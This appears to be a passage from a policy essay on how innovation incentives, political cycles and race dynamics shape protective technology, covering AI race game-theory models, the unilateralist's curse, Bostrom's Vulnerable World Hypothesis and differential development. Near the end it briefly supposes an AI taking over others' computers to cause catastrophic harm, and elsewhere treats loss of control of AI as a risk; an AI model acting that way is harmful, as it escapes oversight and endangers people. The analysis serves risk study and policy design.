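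Patents and prizes may not help, because they reward the inventions firms made without accounting for the ones they passed over. In another version of their abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warned that such policies may even leave society worse off than doing nothing. To design a better policy, policymakers would have to estimate the value of inventions that nobody has made, which is hard for protective technology because experts disagree so much about what is protective.

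Researchers can also crowd into valuable problems instead of easy ones. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, assume a fixed number of researchers who share the expected reward of whatever problem they join. In one of their examples, two researchers have two rounds to solve two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each round, one researcher alone has a 3/8 chance of solving a problem, and two together have a 1/2 chance. If both start on the valuable problem, the expected total over the two rounds is 2.50. If they split up, it is 2.55, because they can still work on the valuable problem in the second round if it hasn't been solved. But when one researcher is already working on the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the lesser problem, so both start on the valuable one.

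The loss in this example is tiny. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that it could reach about 20% in a larger version of the model where researchers never change problems, and could be much greater when they do change and switching is costly. Patents do not fix the crowding because they give rights only over solutions, so nobody owns an unsolved problem. Whether protective research suffers depends on whether it is fashionable. Pandemic defence would lose researchers to more lucrative fields in quiet years, but might attract too many just after an outbreak.

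The conclusion also depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume that a second researcher on a problem adds less than the first. Bryan and Lemus assume that there is no duplication and that researchers can switch problems without loss, so everyone should work on the best problem together and then move on to the next. A funder deciding whether to spread its grants would first need to know how much the teams in a field repeat one another's experiments.

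*Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu 2010) explains why scientists neglect technologies that people will need only later. In the model, a scientist can improve a product that people use now or one that will replace it if conditions change. By the time the replacement is in demand, someone else may have improved on the scientist's version, and current patent law usually lets them do so without paying royalties. Early work on the replacement still helps society, because others build on it, but the scientist may earn nothing from it.

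For example, suppose that conditions have a 50% chance of changing, that each improvement doubles quality, and that the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent. If someone else has a 50% chance of improving on the invention before the second period, the scientist spends 4% of the available time on the replacement, although 16% would be best for society. If that chance is 90%, the scientist spends only 0.2%, while the best share for society rises to 19%. Early work is therefore more valuable to society in faster-moving fields, but the scientist gains less by doing it. Examples include vaccines for viruses that do not yet exist and encryption against quantum computers that nobody has built.

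The scientists in Acemoglu's model care only about money, but he points out that people with unusual interests or beliefs partly correct the problem by working on the replacement technology anyway. A patent system that rewarded all early contributions would correct it fully, but it would require, for example, everyone working on lasers to pay royalties to Einstein and Bohr.

Ericson (2020), in *Picking Winners*, concludes that companies spread scientists over too many technologies, which seems to contradict Acemoglu's model. He assumes that new products take customers from similar ones and that firms ignore this loss when they enter. Governments can then do better by backing only some of the options, even if companies know more about which will succeed. Both models can be right, because Acemoglu's is about the balance between present and future needs and Ericson's is about near-substitutes.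 For example, companies might develop a dozen similar vaccines for this year's virus and none for the next one.

### Why priorities decay

Funders who have started paying for protection may stop even if the danger has not changed. The models above do not explain this well because most of them describe how firms and funders choose projects, not how governments keep promises.

When prevention works, voters cannot see the disaster it prevented. Suppose that without a protective programme, a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. An official with a four-year term would then have a 92% chance of seeing no disaster. If the true risk were only 0.5% a year, the chance would be 98%. Voters therefore learn very little from four quiet years about whether the money was well spent. If the programme costs 10 million a year, an official who cancels it can spend 40 million on things that voters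 notice, with an 8% chance of a disaster before the next election. Over thirty years without the programme, the chance of a disaster is 45%, but by then someone else is probably in charge. Pandemic budgets are especially likely to be neglected in this way between outbreaks.

Costs also come long before benefits. From 1967 the campaign to eradicate smallpox received about $98 million in international aid over roughly ten years, and its success saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. At an interest rate of 3%, those savings are worth $45 billion, or 459 times the aid. This ratio leaves out the affected countries' own spending, which covered two thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders. Yet the campaign almost failed, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". About a third of the aid was compulsory because World Health Organization members had voted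 for it. The case shows how hard it can be to raise money for a distant benefit even when the return is enormous, though it does not show support fading.

Companies that develop vaccines risk governments paying less than they promised. Suppose a government promises to buy 100 million doses at $10 each, a dose costs $2 to make, and the research costs $500 million. At the promised price, the company earns $800 million above its production costs, which covers the research. But once the vaccine exists, the government could offer $3 instead. The company has already spent the research money, so it would still earn $100 million above its production costs by accepting and nothing by refusing. A company that expects this won't start the research. Barrett considers this difficulty of committing to future payment a central obstacle to new vaccines for poor countries, and some forms of pull funding aim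 to overcome it.

Changes of leadership add to the uncertainty, because a project may need several officials in a row to keep a commitment. Even if each is quite reliable by political standards, the project can fail. Suppose that the funder and the regulator in the assurance game each have an independent 80% chance of keeping their commitment through any one election. The chance that both are still committed after three elections is 0.8⁶, or 26%, just above the 25% threshold for the research team to take part. After four elections it is 17%, so the team should refuse at the outset if its work will take that long.

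Governments can protect a priority by giving it to an agency with legal duties and a permanent staff. Nielsen cites the US Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency as part of a gradual shift toward managing risk that has continued since about 1970 through many changes of government. Written rules are weaker when the parties who must enforce them also want to break them. Euro countries agreed on penalties for excessive government borrowing, but the system broke down at its first serious challenge in late 2003 because the threat of punishment was not credible.

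## Models of races and of holding back dangerous technology

A foundation that declines to fund a shared defence loses only its share of the benefit, but a developer that slows work on a dangerous technology may also let a rival develop it first. Researchers usually model this problem as a race in which coming first is worth so much that competitors skip precautions to save time.

### Trading safety for speed

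*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

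Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is 1 or more, they take every precaution. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity *e* lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

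Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. If everyone's capability is public, the risk depends only on the leader's margin over the runner-up and the enmity between teams, *e*. A leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, which is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the safety level is 0.2, so the leader's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

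The table shows the overall chance of disaster when μ is 2, meaning the gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
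| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, but adding teams does not always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

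Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity between them by sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also want research to favour technical approaches that give reckless teams little advantage. They are more cautious about secrecy because it can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what others do. One team's safety work never helps another. The most a team can lose in a disaster is the value of winning, so extinction counts as no worse than total defeat. Later models often reach different conclusions by changing one of these assumptions.

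### Making caution less risky for developers

Drug companies, like AI companies, want to get to market quickly, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* attributes this mainly to regulation, liability and customers, which make failures expensive in established industries. These pressures are weaker for AI companies, so the paper considers what would make them cooperate, that is, maintain an acceptable level of safety work while competing on everything else.

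It identifies five factors: trust that others will be cautious, the value of mutual caution, the loss from being the only cautious company, the gain from being the only reckless one, and the harm if everyone is reckless. Suppose a company gets 3 if it and its rival are both cautious, 2 if it alone is reckless, −3 if it alone is cautious and 0 if both are reckless. It should be cautious only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be. Changing any one of the four payoffs by two units in the right direction lowers this threshold to 50%. Insurance could do this by raising the payoff for being the only cautious company to −1, and a fine could do it by lowering the payoff for being the only reckless one to 0. But if being the only reckless company had a higher payoff than mutual caution, as in a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust would make caution the better choice.

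The paper recommends correcting companies' false beliefs about one another, working jointly on safety problems, increasing outside oversight and rewarding companies that keep to standards. Its examples suggest that oversight needs enforcement. The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators who ignore it. AI developers' pledges have little effect on payoffs unless someone can check and enforce them.

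All of this assumes that coming first is an advantage. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business researchers think entering late is often better. The more this holds for AI, the less reason companies have to rush.

### When racing stops paying

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) are in a prisoner's dilemma. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting risks. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*, but if either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability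 *x*, which is below one half.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. With these values, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 2 and in an assurance game if it is above 2. Even in the assurance game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because the rival's choice already makes both countries lose *c* in full. If the countries choose again every year until someone succeeds, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and slower development is profitable in the meantime, and it requires some way of detecting cheating.

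Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than victory is good. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. For two equal powers in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give the following results in one of their scenarios:

- If losing control of the AI is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both race.
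- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each wants to do what the other does.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races.

Unequal powers may behave differently. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing is the laggard's best chance of catching up. A treaty would then have to offer the laggard more than safety.

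Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, polls, summits and new government safety institutes. These show concern but do not measure how a government would weigh catastrophe against winning the race. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), writing about the United States, argue that if this is true, racing also increases the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

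### Watching rivals and slowing down

A company that can see what its rivals are doing can adjust its pace over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

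The outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.5 and 1 when α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. Below 0.5, the firms cannot keep each other to a safe pace indefinitely. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, so which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. In one example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits, but that is enough to keep it racing.

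Faster safety research makes firms more willing to hold back, so protective work can support restraint even though the two often seem like rival strategies. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the disaster rate is the same at any distance above the safety level, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A higher disaster rate also favours pacing, as does giving more weight to future profits.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. AI companies can have stronger models internally than they have released, which can delay a rival's response and let a firm that cheats build a lead. In the example above, with a constant disaster rate, pacing survives a delay about seven times as long at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous because the teams in their model could use it only to decide how many precautions to skip. Fudenberg and Koh find it useful because a firm that sees its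 rival speed up can retaliate, and the rival knows this. Whether monitoring is worth funding therefore depends on whether developers could still react to the findings.

Other models separate motives that these combine. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the push to race into impatience, harm that falls partly on others, and the contest for first place. Governments would need a different remedy for each. For instance, liability would make a firm pay for harm to others but would do little about a prize that only the winner receives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks that build up over time could make countries willing to cooperate.

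Real people may not respond to danger as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the payoffs for each round. Two safe players get 1 each, two unsafe players get 2 each, and when the choices differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Each unsafe choice also adds to that player's own risk, which takes effect only at the end of the game. Participants tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind, but the planned comparison between levels of risk did not show the expected difference. Because each player's risk was private, the experiment does not show how people would treat a disaster shared with their rivals.

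### Are developers really trapped?

Katja Grace (2022) thinks many people call AI an arms race without checking whether racing benefits the racers. *Let's think about slowing down AI* starts with an arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1, and a player that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each is better off building, whether or not the other builds. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs both players 10. If that chance is 50%, a player that builds alone expects to lose 1, so it prefers to hold back if the other does. If the other builds, it expects to lose 6 by building too and 10 by holding back.

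| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the other holds back | Best choice if the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Only the top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The middle row is an assurance game. At a 50% chance of destruction, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. Grace acknowledges that the boundaries between the rows depend on invented payoffs. She argues that nobody should assume a prisoner's dilemma without giving reasons.

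Grace's critics argue that if a rival will build powerful AI anyway, and there is some chance of surviving it, then it may matter enormously who controls the result, because the rival might have worse values or ignore safety research. Grace replies with a more detailed model in which the other side puts everything into speed, and full caution reduces a player's own chance of winning from 50% to nothing. With the figures she uses, full caution is still the best choice, because she assumes that half the benefit of a player's safety work reaches its rival. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that none of it does. Whether a cautious developer should race may therefore depend heavily on whether its competitors would use its safety research.

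*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes two opponents of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" in a close race, because each side could too easily break out and gain a decisive lead. Hunter Ash argued on social media in 2026 that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. He pointed out that a country with nuclear weapons can retaliate after an attack, whereas one that has held back from AI has nothing to retaliate with.

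The essay disputes Ash's figure. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one side builds, it gets *W* for winning or loses *D* in a catastrophe. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race.

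The worse it is to lose, the surer each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if either side races and an even chance of winning if both do. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71% sure. So Ash is wrong that such countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but his fear of a secret programme is a good reason to want strict verification.

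A commenter on the essay raises the further difficulty that an individual leader may see winning as nearly as valuable as catastrophe is bad, because superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Similarly, Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, even if most people may not. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints in case a clumsier neighbour does so first.

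*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that companies may be racing hard for something that will hurt them, like cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether they contain treasure or soldiers. If Grace is right, better information about the danger could slow developers down without a treaty. If developers instead judge their own interests correctly but do not bear most of the harm, they will carry on until someone changes their incentives. Each account could be true of some developers, so it is worth pursuing both evidence about danger and rules that penalise recklessness.

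### When one mistake is enough

Someone may wrongly expect to gain by building a dangerous technology, even if nobody would. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the unilateralist's curse arises even among pure altruists, because whoever most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

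If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous method, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty laboratories it is 88%. To reduce the risk for ten laboratories to 10%, each laboratory's chance would have to fall to about 1%. The attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret in 1939 likewise required every laboratory to withhold its results.

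If all ten laboratories relied instead on a single assessment with a 10% chance of being wrong, the risk would be only 10%. Sharing information can therefore help, and a vote can help even more. If at least six of the ten had to approve publication, independent errors would lead to publication in only about one in 7,000 cases.

Sandberg notes that the same arithmetic favours protective projects. If ten funders each have a 40% chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. Requiring at least six of the ten to agree would reduce this to 17%. A rule that works very well for holding back dangerous projects can therefore block protective ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly for independent action, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. Funders could apply different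 rules to different decisions, but they would first have to agree on which projects are dangerous.

The odds are much worse for a vaccine that also needs a regulator and a manufacturer. If the funder, the regulator and the manufacturer each have a 40% chance of saying yes, the chance that all three do is 0.4³, or about 6%. Ten possible funders raise this only to 16%, because the regulator or the manufacturer can still refuse. Three independent alternatives at every stage would raise the chance of success to 78% for each stage and 48% for the whole project. A foundation that wants protective technology to reach people may therefore do more good by finding a second manufacturer or another country willing to run trials than by recruiting an eleventh funder.

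## Can a world that coordinates badly steer technology?

A single reluctant regulator can stop a vaccine, and a single careless laboratory can publish a dangerous method. Both problems are worse when nobody can make everyone cooperate. Bostrom suspects that a world like this may eventually invent something that ruins it. If he is right, the lack of cooperation that creates this danger also makes it harder to steer technology away from it.

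Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

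- Weak preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
- Weak global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve its coordination problems, especially when countries think their vital security is at stake.
- Varied motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

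Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The First World War, the 1918 flu and the Second World War together killed less than half that share of humanity. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

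People could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so anyone who managed to light the sand could burn everything in the fire's path. The inhabitants would need a good understanding of chemistry to recognise the danger, and they would then also know how to start the fire.

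### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Bostrom calls this a Type 1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups.

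Bostrom's argument requires only a very small number of people who want to cause a global catastrophe. An online essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one in a million would commit such an act whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, and if only 5% of them each built a bomb, they could destroy 400 cities. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, though, and the argument is weaker if most such people are too disorganised to follow even simple instructions.

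In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful states have a reason to use a devastating weapon. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide missiles in submarines, so neither could safely attack first. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have survived, and the fear of being struck first could have been enough to start a war.

Type 2b vulnerabilities arise when very many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful. Suppose an act saves each person who does it a small share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to get half the world to do it.

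Finally, a Type 0 vulnerability is a hidden flaw that causes disaster when people first use a technology. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fortunately, the Manhattan Project's physicists had been right a decade earlier when they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

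But suppose the physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Germany would build one first. Bostrom would blame rivalry and class the disaster as Type 2a. He reserves Type 0 for disasters that come "from bad luck, not coordination failure", where even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. By his definitions, then, better coordination would not remove every vulnerability.

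### The circularity objection

The argument against steering technology in such a world has three premises:

1. Steering technology toward defence requires reliable coordination among many funders, researchers and governments.
2. The present world lacks reliable coordination.
3. That lack is much of what makes dangerous technologies dangerous.

The worlds that most need to steer technology therefore coordinate too badly to do it. A world that could coordinate well enough to steer could also make and enforce the agreements that would keep it safe, so it would need steering much less.

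How much of the danger comes from poor coordination depends on the type of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Role of poor coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes disaster | A physics experiment turns the planet into "strange matter" | None, by definition |
| 1 | A few people can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | States fail to stop them, and one lax state endangers the rest |
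| 2a | Powerful states gain from using a devastating weapon | Whichever country strikes first survives | Rivals cannot make an agreement that they trust |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | The climate warms by 15 or 20°C | Everyone leaves the sacrifice to others |

The third premise is true of Types 2a and 2b, where everyone would be better off if everyone held back. It is false of Type 0, but that doesn't help much with steering technology. As Bostrom says, differential development makes no sense if the danger of every technology comes as a complete surprise, because people need some clue about which technologies to delay.

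In Type 1 cases, poor coordination is only part of the problem. No treaty will persuade someone who wants to kill millions, but a good defence could work without that person's consent. Nielsen observes that whether a virus can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it, not only on the laws of physics. If enough people had already received a broad vaccine, a recipe for a deadly virus might no longer be a black ball.

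The second premise is true only if "reliable" means close to perfect. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree, and his examples show a world that coordinates unevenly. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though the weapons endangered everyone and cost more than $10 trillion.

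Making a vulnerable world safe may require nearly perfect control, because a single release of an engineered virus could kill billions. But people can change the order in which two technologies arrive with much less control. The objection that a badly coordinated world can't steer technology is convincing only if steering requires control as reliable as complete safety does, and nobody has shown that it does.

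### What one researcher or funder can do

Steering technology also takes less cooperation than the first premise suggests. As Sandberg points out, one willing funder can start a protective project. Bostrom thinks it is "worth making the attempt" for any researcher, funder, entrepreneur, regulator or legislator who cares about the long term. Some choices seem obvious to him even without a general theory of defence. For instance, he thinks scientists should not work on laser isotope separation, which could make it cheaper to enrich uranium for bombs, and funders should support better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

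Scientists often justify risky work by saying somebody else will do it if they don't. Bostrom replies that anyone who works on a discovery must have some effect on when it arrives, or the work would be a waste of time. Suppose ten teams are looking for a dangerous method, and each would take 20 years on average to find it alone. If their chances are independent and stay the same from month to month, one of the ten will find it after two years on average. If one team stops, the other nine will take about 2.2 years, which delays the discovery by nearly three months. The delay would be shorter if the team's members joined a rival.

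Anyone who discovers a hazard faces Szilard's dilemma when warning others, because a vague warning may not persuade anyone and a detailed one may teach people how to exploit the hazard. Nielsen thinks that early warnings about AI inspired several people who wanted power to start what became the leading AI companies. If so, some of the people who tried hardest to slow AI down may have sped it up.

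### What a shorter gap is worth

Even a short delay can be valuable if a defence is on its way. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives four years before the defence against it, and that each year without the defence carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all four years is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the gap carries a risk of about 19%. If the gap were two years, the risk would be about 10%.

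Shortening the four-year gap by even one month lowers the risk by about 0.35 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed 15% of the world's 8 billion people, that reduction would save about 4 million lives on average.

In this example, either delaying the dangerous technology by two years or bringing the defence forward by two years would lower the risk to 10%, but speeding up the defence usually needs fewer participants. Speeding up science in general would not help if it brought both technologies forward by the same amount, because the gap between them would stay the same.

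All of this assumes the defence eventually arrives and works. Bostrom concedes that differential development alone is not a solution where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is fully developed. He thinks nuclear weapons may be such a case. If no defence ever came, a 5% yearly risk would compound to 92% over fifty years. Delaying the technology by two years would lower that only to 91.5%. People might still want the two years, but they would eventually need a different solution.

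Many defences fall between these extremes. A defence that cut the yearly risk from 5% to 1% would lower the risk over fifty years from 92% to 39%. That would still be terrible, but it would give people more time to find something better.

### Defences that need less agreement

Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". In *d/acc*, he imagines a 2042 pandemic in a world with widespread air filtering and pocket virus detectors. Only 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask when their detector beeps and stay home if infected, but the outbreak still dies out.

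Simple arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and anyone who follows the rules infects nobody. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so more than two thirds of people must follow the rules. If air filters halve the spread, the threshold falls to one third. Filters would therefore end an outbreak that would keep growing with 60% compliance alone.

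Air filters reduce how much people need to cooperate during an emergency. Someone has to install them beforehand, but an office owner can do this without waiting for other owners, and the people inside benefit from cleaner air straight away. Secure software has a similar advantage. A defence of this kind would be much harder to find against Type 2a vulnerabilities, because a shield that protects one country may frighten its rival into attacking.

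Buterin also thinks that better defences would make politics more cooperative. In his view, a world that favours attack tends toward constant war and then rule by the strongest, while democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. One country doesn't establish a general pattern, but if he is right, early defensive work could make later agreements easier.

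### Changing what institutions reward

Laws and markets can change, so the world's ability to coordinate is not fixed, contrary to the circularity objection. Nielsen describes the task as getting a liberal society to give strong priority to protective technology while keeping its liberal values. He considered asking for absolute priority but feared this would create a culture so devoted to safety that it harmed itself in the long run.

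Self-interest would then motivate some of the safety work that now depends on altruism. In his other set of notes, Nielsen suggests a danger tax on AI, similar to a carbon tax. Suppose that a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage to people who never bought it. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the government taxed the company by that amount, the company would have good reason to spend $30 million a year to halve the risk, because it would save $50 million in tax. Without the tax, it has little reason to spend anything.

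The tax rate is hard to set. If some experts put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and others put it at 1 in 100,000, the correct tax could be $1 billion or $10 million. Legal liability doesn't require a forecast, because courts award damages after the harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe on this scale. Buterin suggests also making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to do catastrophic harm. Many organisations would then have a financial reason to improve their security before any attack.

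Passing such a law requires coordination too, so the objection still applies, but less strongly, because a legislature can bind everyone in a country by majority vote and no body can do that for the whole world. The serious problem is competition between countries, because a government that taxes dangerous research may lose the industry to one that doesn't. Nielsen doesn't claim to know how to make markets favour protective technology. His reply shows that the objection is not decisive, but not that governments will make the necessary changes in time.

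### Why not simply ban it?

If people can coordinate well enough to slow a technology down, perhaps they should stop it altogether. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that nobody has explained why differential development is easier or more effective than bans and moratoriums. Differential development would require governments to know years in advance which technologies will be dangerous. They would then have to speed some up and slow others down worldwide, although the technologies depend on one another. Cremer and Kemp consider an outright ban simpler, and cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war as a sign that bans can work.

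They suspect that many writers on existential risk favour steering technology because they believe it is unstoppable or want what it will bring. One of their examples is the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranked AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century in his book *The Precipice*. He recommended research to make AI safe, but did not recommend delaying or stopping it.

Their criticism is strongest against slowing technology down. A partial slowdown needs as many participants as a ban and would be harder to check. Inspectors can see whether a laboratory is doing forbidden work, but not whether it is working 30% more slowly than it otherwise would. A ban also gives everyone a clear limit to uphold, whereas governments could argue endlessly about the right speed.

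The criticism is weaker for speeding up defences, since this does not require anyone to give anything up. It also overstates how precise the timing has to be. In the earlier example, every month cut from the gap reduced the risk, so nobody needed to hit a particular date. A policy only needs to slow the dangerous technology more than the defence. Restrictions on virus research could fail to do this if they delayed vaccines just as much.

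Bostrom is also less opposed to bans than the criticism suggests. He thinks halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but accepts that giving up particularly dangerous lines of research can make sense. Opponents can also hold back a technology without a ban. Nielsen thinks opposition to nuclear power plausibly made some nuclear technologies so expensive to develop that nobody pursued them, although he doesn't say whether this was good for humanity. A policy can therefore combine bans, taxes and protective research.

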